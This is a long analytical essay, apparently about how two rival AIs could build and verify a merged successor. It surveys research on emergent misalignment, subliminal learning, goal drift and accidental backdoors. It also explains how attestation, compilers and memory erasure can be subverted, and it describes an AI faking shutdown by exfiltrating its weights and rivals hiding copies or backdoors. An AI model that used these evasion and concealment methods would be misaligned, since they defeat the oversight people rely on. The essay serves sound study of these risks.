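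The agents in the 2021 study had one part that chose moves and another that estimated how good each situation was. The estimating part scored positions next to the end wall highest, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it did so all 114 times it reached it and kept going right, away from the positions scored highest. The estimating part was a poor guide to what the agent did in this case, which weakens the suggestion that parties could merge their goals by averaging the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes.

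### Two successors that agree in training

A compromise goal is especially exposed to this problem because it has to settle conflicts between the parents, and training may include few close conflicts. Suppose A and B train the successor only on sites like the mountain and the valley. One possible successor gives telescopes and gardens equal weight. Another has learned a weight of 0.3 for telescopes and 0.7 for gardens. Each builds whatever scores higher:

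| Site | Options | Successor with equal weights | Successor with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain (in training) | 20 telescopes or 2 gardens | 10 against 1: telescopes | 6 against 1.4: telescopes |
| Valley (in training) | 2 telescopes or 20 gardens | 1 against 10: gardens | 0.6 against 14: gardens |
| Ridge (new) | 12 telescopes or 10 gardens | 6 against 5: telescopes | 3.6 against 7: gardens |
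| Plain (new) | 10 telescopes or 12 gardens | 5 against 6: gardens | 3 against 8.4: gardens |

The two successors make the same choices throughout training. If they later find 40 ridges and 40 plains, the one that weights telescopes and gardens equally builds 480 of each, and the other builds 880 gardens and no telescopes. Any weight on telescopes between 1/11 and 10/11 fits every training case.

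Near ties serve the same purpose as the randomly placed coin. If A and B add the ridge and the plain to the training, only weights between about 0.45 and 0.55 still fit, and closer ties would narrow the range further. But the trade-off may also depend on things that never varied in training, such as whether the millionth telescope is worth as much as the first. A and B would have to think of each of these and include cases that distinguish the possibilities.

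They could instead write the weights into readable code, but networks would still have to recognise telescopes and gardens. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape. If every telescope in the successor's training had a white dome, the successor might later count empty domes as telescopes, and A would bear the loss.

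Other mistakes would hurt both parties. Langosco and colleagues also rewarded agents for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. A successor that gathered steel and energy throughout its training might keep hoarding them.

These agents were small networks playing simple games. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it may infer the intended goal more often. In some experiments, however, training such models on a task changed their behaviour far outside that task.

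### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), such models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

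*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested. The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated it in GPT-4o but cites an earlier study that did not find it in Qwen3-32B.

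The researchers in these experiments chose bad examples on purpose, which the parties would not do. But a collection large enough to train a capable successor will contain some bad advice mixed with much more good material. Dubiński and colleagues tested such mixtures. When 20% of the training examples for GPT-4o were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful answers, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked it to format its answers as pieces of Python code. Further training on 10,000 helpful examples did not remove the effect from models trained only on insecure code.

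In another test, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. It behaved as if it had a backdoor triggered by resemblance to the bad examples, though nobody had planted one. An accidental backdoor like this should be easier to find than sabotage, because the trigger isn't deliberately hidden. The parties have the training data and can write test questions that resemble each part of it.

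They would also need to measure several kinds of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares 104 combinations of models and training data. Among pairs with similar scores on the usual questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour, most often deception.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Both parents are capable AIs, so they could easily write training examples for the successor. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that examples written by a model can pass on traits that don't appear in them, an effect called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers, then discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. They trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining answers, and it often came to prefer owls too.

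*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation of subliminal learning. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, then under suitable conditions any adjustment that makes its outputs more like the teacher's also moves its weights in the teacher's direction. The student therefore picks up other traits of the teacher, whatever the data is about.

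Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common training method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In the paper's tests, the effect vanished when training changed all the weights, and usually when the student's standing instructions differed from those used in training. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with its training instructions and 12.9% of the time without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

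*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, that limiting how much a model changes in training strengthens the transfer. A student trained on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time if all its weights could change, and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA addition. Other ways of limiting the change also strengthened the transfer, as did using more distinct examples. Tang and colleagues also obtained the transfer while changing all the weights of a small model. The parties would probably train all the successor's weights, which weakens the effect, but on far more data than any of these experiments used, which may strengthen it.

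The transfer depends heavily on how closely the two models are related. In Tang and colleagues' tests on small models, when the teacher and student came from the same model, the student ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison model in 97% of runs. The median gain among these students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of training data, this happened in 19% of runs, and the median gain was 0.8 points, though one student gained 61. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals and found no transfer in either direction between two unrelated models.

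This matters if the parties build the successor from an existing network. If they started from A's network and each parent wrote half the examples, A's half would probably pass on more of A's traits than B's half would of B's. Even with a neutral starting point, equal shares may not have equal effects, since Tang and colleagues found that transfer between two models could be far stronger in one direction than in the other. Feng and colleagues found that a model's bias passed to a student even when the model's preferences were used only to select examples from an existing collection. The parties would therefore also have to be careful about which of them filters the data.

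Nobody has shown that this process can change how a model prioritises competing goals. Most of the evidence concerns favourite animals, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that studies using teachers with such preferences cannot show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. The difference matters to B, because a successor that built more telescopes would harm B, while one that only mentioned them more often would do little harm. The paper also identifies acquired traits from the change in a student's weights, without examining the training data. The parties could try this on their successor, although the method has so far worked on small LoRA changes to an existing model.

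### Drift over long runs

A successor that starts with the right goal must also keep it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with AI agents managing a simulated investment fund. Each agent had a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It then received news stories and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no instruction to change its goal. The drift score measures how much smaller a share of its budget the agent invested in line with its original goal than it did in a run without this pressure.

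All four models drifted to some degree. When simply given the goal of making a profit, they scored from 0.51 to 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. Telling the agents that profit was their only goal reduced the drift considerably. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation and found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built computer games from a written specification in runs averaging about 1,000 model calls. Judging by their logs, the agents rarely lost track of the goal, but no one was trying to persuade them to abandon it.

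Menon and colleagues also had newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several models that had resisted the emails and news stories adopted the older model's drift. Others seemed to recognise the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. When the goal changed partway through a run, models often invested new money correctly but failed to sell the holdings they had inherited. A successor would inherit two parties' records, plans and half-finished projects, and might keep building B's gardens after the compromise goal required it to stop.

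### Learning, self-modification and further successors

The agents' weights never changed in these trading simulations. A successor that lasts for centuries will probably learn, modify itself and eventually build replacements, and each of these could change its goal in a different way.

Learning can change an agent's goals without anyone deciding to change them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through a set of programming problems three times and save the strategies that had worked. Its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% once it could use those strategies, although nobody had tried to corrupt it. Every model that trained on tasks it had generated itself also became less safe. In other tests, agents copied whatever had earned good feedback before, and one medical agent merely reassured a patient who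 had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

An agent that wants telescopes has a reason not to deliberately turn itself into one that doesn't, but a change made for another purpose, such as speed, could alter that goal by accident. Agents can be careless about such changes. In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents that wrote their own tools created and reused potentially vulnerable ones in over 76% of cases, and agents that looked for tools elsewhere failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. Those models date from 2025. A capable successor should be more careful, but its changes would also be harder to check.

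When the successor builds a replacement from a new network, training does not guarantee that the replacement will share its goals. Its parents had the same problem when they built the successor. In *AI 2027*, the people who made Agent-4 had this problem, and Agent-4 faces it with its own replacement.

A real successor would have to find a misaligned replacement's faults before it could repair them, and the AI examiner in AuditBench often missed hidden behaviour even with its best tools. Dubiński and colleagues' repair attempts also show that a fix can appear to work while the fault survives in a narrower form. A successor might do better with more capable tools and centuries to work in, but it would have to judge for itself whether its repairs had worked.

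### Keeping a goal by error correction

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out a case for optimism in 2022. A person's values change with age, illness and experience, and nobody can restore an earlier version of them, whereas a digital agent can store exact copies of its goal in many places and compare them.

Suppose each copy of a bit, a 0 or a 1, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between two checks. A majority vote among three copies is wrong only if at least two have flipped, which has a probability of about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million. With nine copies, at least five must flip, and the probability is about 1 in 8 trillion. Each check restores the damaged copies, so errors don't accumulate, and the parties can make the risk as small as they like by adding copies. The same method can protect a whole mind, if the successor keeps its original version and consults it about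 important decisions.

The arithmetic holds only if the copies fail independently. If all nine share a flaw in their training, or read the same misleading report, they will make the same mistake and the vote will be unanimous. Building the copies in different ways would help, but then the parties would have several successors to verify.

A more basic objection is that a goal can go wrong without any bit changing. The CoinRun agent reached the coin when the coin was always at the end of the level, then ran past it when the coin was elsewhere, with the same weights both times. Error correction would have preserved that mistake. It would also preserve a stored definition of "telescope" that no longer fits because people or machines have invented instruments its writers never imagined.

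The method also works poorly for a successor that learns. A vote can detect any difference between two versions of a network, but learning means that some differences must be allowed and others rejected. That requires separating the successor's goal from its skills, which nobody can do reliably in a trained network. The original version could examine each new one, but the gap in ability between them would grow. Freezing the successor avoids this problem but prevents it from improving.

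Redundancy therefore works best for goals written in readable code and for successors that change little. If the compromise goal is wrong from the start, good protection makes matters worse. In the AI Futures Project scenario, AIs can "goal guard", meaning they prevent further training from changing their goals, so developers can correct the fault only by starting again with a new model. After a merger, nobody could do that unless the parties kept themselves running as guardians.

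### What honest errors do to the bargain

Suppose again that a sound merger is worth 100, split equally, and that each party expects 40 without one. If there is a 10% chance that the successor wastes resources and leaves each party with 20, each expects 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47. This is less than the 50 each would get from a sound merger, but still more than the 40 each expects without one. Both parties would want to find the fault, so each can believe the other's warnings and they can share the work of looking for it.

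Now suppose the 10% risk is of a lopsided successor, which gives one party 80 and the other 20. Each is equally likely to get the 80, so each party's expected payoff is still 50, but this error does more damage to the negotiations.

Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is cheating, and that a cheat's tilt towards gardens would be visible half the time. Honest training produces an accidental tilt towards gardens 5% of the time. If A then finds such a tilt, the probability that B is cheating rises to

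(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.34

A's confidence in B's honesty has fallen from 95% to 66%, and A needs to be 80% sure before it merges. Correcting the tilt wouldn't restore A's confidence, because if B cheated, it may have hidden something else. If A had instead found that the successor wasted steel, which hurts B as much as A, A's opinion of B would hardly have changed.

If B finds that the successor's goals accidentally favour B, it gains by keeping quiet, and if it reports the bias, A may wonder what B hasn't reported. If B cheats and A catches it, B can also claim that the bias was an accident.

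The parties could train the successor several times with different random seeds. A tilt that came from chance should vary between runs, sometimes favouring telescopes and sometimes gardens, while one that came from the data would probably recur. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer of a trait depended much more on the particular set of examples a teacher generated than on the random seed in the student's training. But A could not tell from a recurring tilt whether B had passed on its preferences unintentionally or had written the examples to do so. Honest parties therefore have a reason to keep text written by either parent out of the training data, even if that makes the successor less capable.

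## Confirming that the verified design is what actually runs

Suppose A and B have agreed on a successor's design. They have read its rules, examined its weights and kept fingerprints of both. A still has to find out whether the machine that receives the resources will run that design.

### The decoy problem

Nisan, a commenter quoted in *Proof of Collusion*, an online post about cooperation between AIs, describes the simplest way to cheat. An AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if the other side does, and presents it as its own source code. The other side verifies the program and cooperates. The first AI then defects, because the program it showed never controlled its actions. The other side's proofs about the program were correct, but they did not show that the AI was running it.

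Joint construction makes it harder for B to substitute a different design, because A sees the successor's machine from the first delivery of parts. But B could still swap the software between the last inspection and the handover, run the approved program on the jointly built machine while a second machine next door makes the decisions, or supply chips that follow the approved program except on certain occasions.

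An AI can confirm that a machine runs the verified design only by observing the machine. Probing the processor might work for a simple chip, but a current AI chip has around a hundred billion transistors or more, and no inspector can follow them all. Nisan thought a combination of secure hardware, audits of chip factories and short checkable proofs about chip designs might solve the problem.

### Remote attestation, step by step

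Companies that rent computers have a milder version of A's problem. A bank that runs its software on a cloud company's machine cannot see what the cloud company does to it. Chip makers therefore sell processors with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that is meant to keep even the computer's owner from reading or changing what is inside. Remote attestation is a procedure by which the processor sends the bank signed evidence of the software in that area. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out a general model of it for internet engineers. Products differ in detail, but the procedure usually goes like this:

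| Step | What A has to trust |
|---|---|
| 1. The chip maker puts a secret in each chip and certifies the keys that come from it. | That the maker guards its keys and has built no backdoor into the chip |
| 2. When the protected software starts, the chip calculates its fingerprint. | The chip's own built-in software, which does the calculation |
| 3. A sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before. | Only A's source of random numbers |
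| 4. The chip puts the number and the fingerprint into a report and signs it. | That nobody has extracted the signing key or altered the stored fingerprint |
| 5. A checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the maker's root key. | The root key, and the maker's list of withdrawn certificates |
| 6. A compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. | Whoever supplied the expected fingerprint |

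The random number in the third step proves that the report is fresh. Without it, B could record a report while the approved software was running, load something else, and send A the old recording.

The chip maker is the root of trust, so every later check depends on its honesty. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, says users must assume that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, that it keeps its root keys secure, that the software on its security processor has no exploitable flaws, and that its online service issues authentic certificates. A rival that controlled AMD, or had stolen its root key, could make any machine pass these checks.

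NVIDIA has an even larger part in the checks on its own AI chips. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how a customer's software checks an H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. The chip's report contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a component such as its built-in software. The customer's software uses one NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been withdrawn and another to fetch the expected fingerprints. But it uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a tampered driver cannot substitute a false one. Most of the system is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, NVIDIA's published driver code, and experiments.

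Attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but not whether that code is any good. Parties to a merger can accept this limit because they judge the design separately. They also need to check the successor's weights, which the machine may load after it fingerprints its startup software. The approved software can fingerprint the weights itself and reject any that don't match the successor's.

### AI chips in 2026

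*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a customer using NVIDIA's current Blackwell chips checks two reports, one from the Intel processor that runs the protected software and one from the NVIDIA chip. Each report depends on its manufacturer's root key, so A has to trust both companies.

The slowdown from protected mode is tolerable. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured a Blackwell chip doing a neural network's basic arithmetic at 99.8% of its normal speed in protected mode. Complete language models ran 13% to 27% slower, mainly because data has to cross an encrypted path between the processor and the chip, but software changes recovered much of the lost speed. Both researchers work for Phala, a confidential computing company, and most of their headline figures come from single runs.

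They also found a gap that would matter more to a merger. A large successor needs many chips connected by a switching network. A customer can check each chip, but not the program that configures the network or the tables that route its data, which the machine's owner still controls. Control of the switches would be a good place for B to start.

### When the rival owns the machine

In 2025 and 2026 researchers showed several times that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat attestation. WireTap, from September 2025, used less than $1,000 of equipment and took under 45 minutes to obtain a key that could sign false reports for an Intel system with an older type of memory, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. TEE.fail followed a month later and worked against newer memory and the latest protections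 from Intel and AMD. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute attack in which someone who already controls the operating system fits a small device between a memory module and its slot. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips, because NVIDIA's scheme relies on the protected software on the main processor.

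The most recent case is almost exactly the decoy problem. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used $159 of parts to build a device that an attacker can install in minutes. On Intel machines, they started their own system, replaced its recorded fingerprint with a legitimate system's, and requested a report from the processor. The processor signed the report, so their system passed as the legitimate one.

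SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD responded that the attack falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access. That partly addresses the risk for a bank using a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose, but it doesn't help A if B owns the machine and has had years to work on it. WireTap's discoverers advised networks that rely on such hardware to stop admitting arbitrary participants as trusted members, and in a merger B is such a participant.

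TEE.fail and an earlier attack, Battering RAM, both exploit the way current processors encrypt their memory. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, thinks it unrealistic to wait for new hardware that fixes this and proposes checking a machine's location in the meantime. An organisation with well-guarded premises signs a certificate for the unique number of each processor it owns, and a customer compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence. The comparison takes a few milliseconds, but the method assumes that no attacker can reach the organisation's own machines.

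The parties could adapt this by guarding one building together and both certifying the processors inside. Their guards would have to stop physical attacks, while attestation would catch attempts to change the software from outside. Even with attestation, the parties would still need to observe the machine together.

Guards would also help against another weakness, which is that a customer may check a genuine machine and then send its data to a different one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. Attestation of AI chips also does not show where a chip is, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026). Two parties standing in the same hall can follow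 the cable from the machine they checked to the systems it will control, but this would not show what B was running on undeclared computers elsewhere.

### The compiler that hides its own corruption

The fingerprint in an attestation report identifies machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. People usually read source code, which a program called a compiler translates into machine code. If the compiler is corrupt, A can approve every line of the successor's fallback rule and still get a machine that doesn't follow it.

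Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that reading the compiler's source code would not help either. His attack had three parts:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
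3. The attacker uses the changed compiler once, then deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean. But compiling the clean compiler with the corrupt one produces another corrupt compiler, so the secret password survives every new version. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). He added that the same trick could be hidden in other tools and in the instructions inside a processor, and that it is harder to find at each lower level.

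In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler published diverse double-compiling, a test for this attack, and he developed it further in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. Suppose B supplies a compiler as machine code, C, together with its source code, S, and claims that compiling S with C produces C. A has another compiler, T, from somewhere else.

1. A translates S with T and gets a working compiler, C₁. Its machine code differs from C, because T chooses different instructions.
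2. A translates S again, this time with C₁, and gets C₂.
3. A compares C₂ with C, bit by bit.

If B translated S faithfully, C and C₁ are both translations of S, so they do the same job and must produce the same output when given S. C₂ is then identical to C. If C has hidden additions that S lacks, C₂ and C differ. Wheeler used the test successfully on GCC, a widely used compiler, and it exposed a Lisp compiler that researchers had deliberately corrupted.

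The test assumes that T does not contain the same corruption as C. T can be slow, or even corrupt in some unrelated way, as long as it translates S correctly. The compiler must also give the same output every time, and A still has to read S, because the test shows only that the machine code matches the source. A human team usually has to pick T from compilers that other people wrote, but a capable AI could privately write its own simple compiler, which B could hardly have corrupted in advance. Instead of using such a test, the seL4 project extended its kernel's proof to the machine code, so that users need not trust the compiler.

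The test works because a compiler has a single correct output for each input. Two AIs that write software from the same specification will produce different programs, so comparing the bits would be uninformative. A can partly address this by accepting only source code from B's AI, which A can read and compile with its own tools.

A network that B's AI has trained or edited is harder to check, because it has no source code. The closest equivalent is the training recipe, which both parties can run separately. If each also uses its own compilers, identical weights would show that neither side's tools had altered the result, unless both sets of tools shared a flaw.

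### Getting the same numbers twice

Even honest parties would not normally get identical weights, because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. An AI chip splits a long sum among thousands of units and may combine the parts in a different order each time, and different chips may also use different orders. In training, each step starts from the results of the last one, so a tiny difference grows until the two sets of weights have few digits in common.

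An exact match is far safer than accepting small differences, because B could hide changes among them. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed one way to get an exact match. They did the arithmetic with more digits than the final weights needed and rounded the results at set points. When a number was so close to a rounding boundary that two machines might round it differently, the trainer recorded which way it had rounded, and the checker followed that record. Three different NVIDIA chips then produced identical weights for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

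Today's leading models are thousands of times larger, and all three chips came from one company. Two rivals using chips from different makers would see larger differences. They could avoid these differences by designing the successor to calculate in whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, but this makes training harder and may make the successor less capable.

If the two runs disagree, the parties can find the point of divergence by comparing fingerprints of the weights, which each party keeps at, say, 1,000 stages. They compare the fingerprints at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of the half that must contain the first difference, and so on. Ten comparisons identify the first stage at which the runs diverge, and the parties only need to repeat that stage.

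A running successor is easier to check, because A only needs to reproduce individual answers. With the same weights, question and random numbers, the network should give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. In 2025 Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one question 1,000 times to a large language model set to always choose the likeliest next word, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server processed questions in groups of varying size, which changed the order in which numbers were added. After the company rewrote the relevant software, all 1,000 answers were identical, although a first version on a smaller model took about twice as long.

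A checker can also allow for a little noise. Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could reliably tell a model from a compressed version of itself after about 300 words or pieces of words, by comparing its output with that of a trusted copy that used the same random numbers. Such tests expose a wholesale swap of the weights. Parties that did not want to share the weights could use zero-knowledge proofs instead, but these would take much more computation.

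Spot checks often miss rare substitutions. Suppose the successor gives a million answers during a trial period and A recomputes a random 1% of them. If B has altered 500, the chance that A misses them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If B has altered five, A misses them all 95% of the time, and even one altered answer is enough if it transfers something as large as a planet. A could recompute every answer in the trial, but B could wait until A has shut down before altering any.

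### Two rivals with no common supplier

Every method so far needs at least one component that A trusts. If A and B each get their chips from factories under their own influence, neither will accept the other's chips, and either may have infiltrated a third maker.

The two AIs could buy chips on the open market and choose them at random. B would then have to sabotage a large share of all the chips on sale to have a good chance of getting enough sabotaged ones into the successor. An inspector who picks a warhead from a deployed missile also relies on the owner not having known which one would be chosen.

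They could also take some of the chips apart and inspect them under a microscope, which destroys them. Suppose 1,000 chips arrive and A picks 100 at random to inspect this way. If B has sabotaged 50 chips, the chance that A's sample misses all 50 is about 0.5%. If B has sabotaged only one, the chance of missing it is 90%. This method therefore works well only for designs in which no single chip can do much harm.

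Inspecting a chip under a microscope can reveal sabotage, but not reliably. In a 2023 study, Endres Puschner and colleagues made 40 small changes to the designs of four chips and compared electron microscope images of the finished chips with the original designs. They found 37 of the changes. The three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres, and current AI chips have much finer features. Sabotage can also leave the visible layout unchanged. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues designed an attack that changes only the electrical type of a few transistors, though another team showed a year later that the right kind of microscopy can reveal such changes.

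The most thorough option is to build the hardware together. Both parties would check the design, watch the factory make the chips, and each examine samples with its own instruments, so that neither has to trust the other's. This is slow; in the AI Futures Project's scenario, making enough chips that run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year, even with all the world's factories available to the AIs. Building together is much easier with old technology, whose larger features are easier to inspect, but a large neural network would run very slowly on old chips.

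The parties could combine the two kinds. They would build a small, simple chip together, with features large enough to examine, to run the transfer rules and the gatekeeper. The heavy calculations would run twice, on A's fast chips and on B's. The simple chip would compare the two results and pass on an order only if they matched exactly. B's chips could then block an order but not forge one, unless A's chips contained the same sabotage. This arrangement doubles the computing and requires different makers' chips to agree exactly, which nobody has yet shown for a large network. A single faulty chip could also halt the successor, so it would need spare parts from both sides.

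### How long a check stays valid

An attestation report describes the software at the moment it started. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD processors that needs no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, they could forge attestation reports. They could also let a genuine system pass its check, then switch on a mode that exposed its memory to the machine's owner without the system detecting it.

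AMD has issued updates for Fabricked, but the researchers had told the company about it in August 2025. For about eight months, customers were checking reports that a few people knew could be forged. Up-to-date software doesn't guarantee that reports are genuine either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret seed behind the signing keys of AMD's first processors with this protection. Anyone with such a seed could sign reports that look like the processor's own. A party that checks a machine today therefore relies on nobody having already found another such flaw.

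A customer can deal with this by checking again after each update, but a party that has shut down cannot check again. Most of these attacks need control of the machine, though, and once both parties have shut down and left no copies, the successor controls its own machines. A's check therefore has to hold mainly from the last inspection until B shuts down. During that time the parties can keep the machine under constant joint guard, with no outside connections, and compare its fingerprint again just before the handover.

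A quick transfer has the advantage of giving B less time to tamper with the machine. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that B gets into the machine undetected. After one year A can be 90% confident that B has not, after two years 81%, and after three years 73%. If A needs 80%, a transfer in instalments over three years would be too slow even if A had no other doubts. The drawback of a quick transfer is that A has less time to notice a faulty successor.

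Sabotage that B built in before the last inspection doesn't expire in this way. It stays until the successor replaces the part that contains it. Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so a successor that lasts for centuries will replace all its hardware many times. It will have to inspect the new chips itself, and if B corrupted the parts that do the inspecting, the replacements can inherit the fault, as Thompson's compilers did.

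## Confirming that the old agents have shut down and left no copies

Even when the right successor runs on chips that haven't been tampered with, A can still lose if B has only pretended to shut down. A would have given everything to a successor with a hidden rival that knows how the successor works.

An AI has no body that others can inspect to confirm it has shut down. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib ask how the law could tell which AI caused a harm. In their opening example, an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a household's internet connection and brings in AIs from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents call about illegal access to a defence contractor's network. By then some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection. A party that had worked this way for years might be honest and still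 not know everything it had left running.

B's shutdown therefore has to cover more than the machine that A sees B switch off:

| What has to end | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| B's weights, including backups and compressed versions | Any computer with enough memory could start B again |
| B's memories, such as its plans and records | Another AI could use them to carry on B's work |
| Running instances of B, perhaps thousands | One that nobody counted could continue |
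| Agents that B instructed, including smaller AIs and hired people | They could go on following B's last instructions |
| Promises that third parties made to B | A company that B paid could restart a backup in ten years |

The parties can't delete all of B's memories, because the successor needs some of them, such as the list of B's factories. They would have to agree on which records to hand over, and detailed records might be enough to train an imitation of B.

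Arbel and colleagues propose that an AI-run company sign each legal act with a digital certificate, and that the law ignore any act without one. This could help with property and contracts. Parties to a merger could cancel B's certificates and issue new ones to the successor, so that B's old agents could no longer sell its land. But the system wouldn't stop a person who has secretly promised B a favour from keeping that promise.

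### Why a party would keep a copy

B accepted the compromise because it was better for B than no deal. B would still rather fill the whole planet with gardens, so it has a motive to keep a copy even if it bargained honestly. The copy could wait for a chance to seize the successor's resources, or trigger a backdoor that B planted in the successor during training.

B might also keep a copy as insurance. If it is only 80% sure that the successor is sound, it thinks there is a 20% chance that it will shut down and get nothing, and a copy might recover something in that case. An honest party has this motive too, so if A found a copy, it couldn't tell from that alone whether B had meant it for defence or attack.

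The AI Futures Project scenario includes a false shutdown. Before the Chinese company DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4, the AI secretly sends its weights to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud companies around the world. In a comment on the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo concedes that Agent-4 simply accepting shutdown was a flaw in one ending of *AI 2027*.

### Proving that a device is empty

Perito and Tsudik (2010) proposed a way to show that a device has erased its memory. They focused on the small computers in vehicles and railways, whose operators need to know that no malicious or leftover code remains. They reasoned that a device with a full memory has no room for anything else.

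Suppose B has a drive that holds one terabyte, enough for a network with a trillion weights of one byte each. A could check it in this way:

1. B disconnects the drive and its controller from everything except A's cable.
2. A sends one terabyte of random data, and the device stores all of it.
3. A sends a fresh random number.
4. The device calculates a fingerprint of that number followed by the whole terabyte, and returns it.
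5. A does the same calculation on its own copy of the data and compares the results.

Sending the data at 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The device can't compress random data, so if it wants to keep something else, it must discard some of the data and guess the missing bits. Each missing bit halves its chance of returning the right fingerprint. If it keeps 100 bits of something else, the chance falls to about 1 in 10³⁰. The random number must arrive after the data, because a device that already had the number could calculate the fingerprint as the data passed through, without storing any of it.

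The formal definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires that, at some point in every successful run, the device's memory matches the verifier's data, which must be as large as the device's whole writable memory. A therefore needs to know how much memory the device really has. Solid-state drives usually contain several percent more memory than the computer can use, to replace parts that wear out. On a one-terabyte drive, a spare 7% is 70 gigabytes, enough for a network with 70 billion one-byte weights. A would have to open and inspect some of the drives, or write to the memory chips directly.

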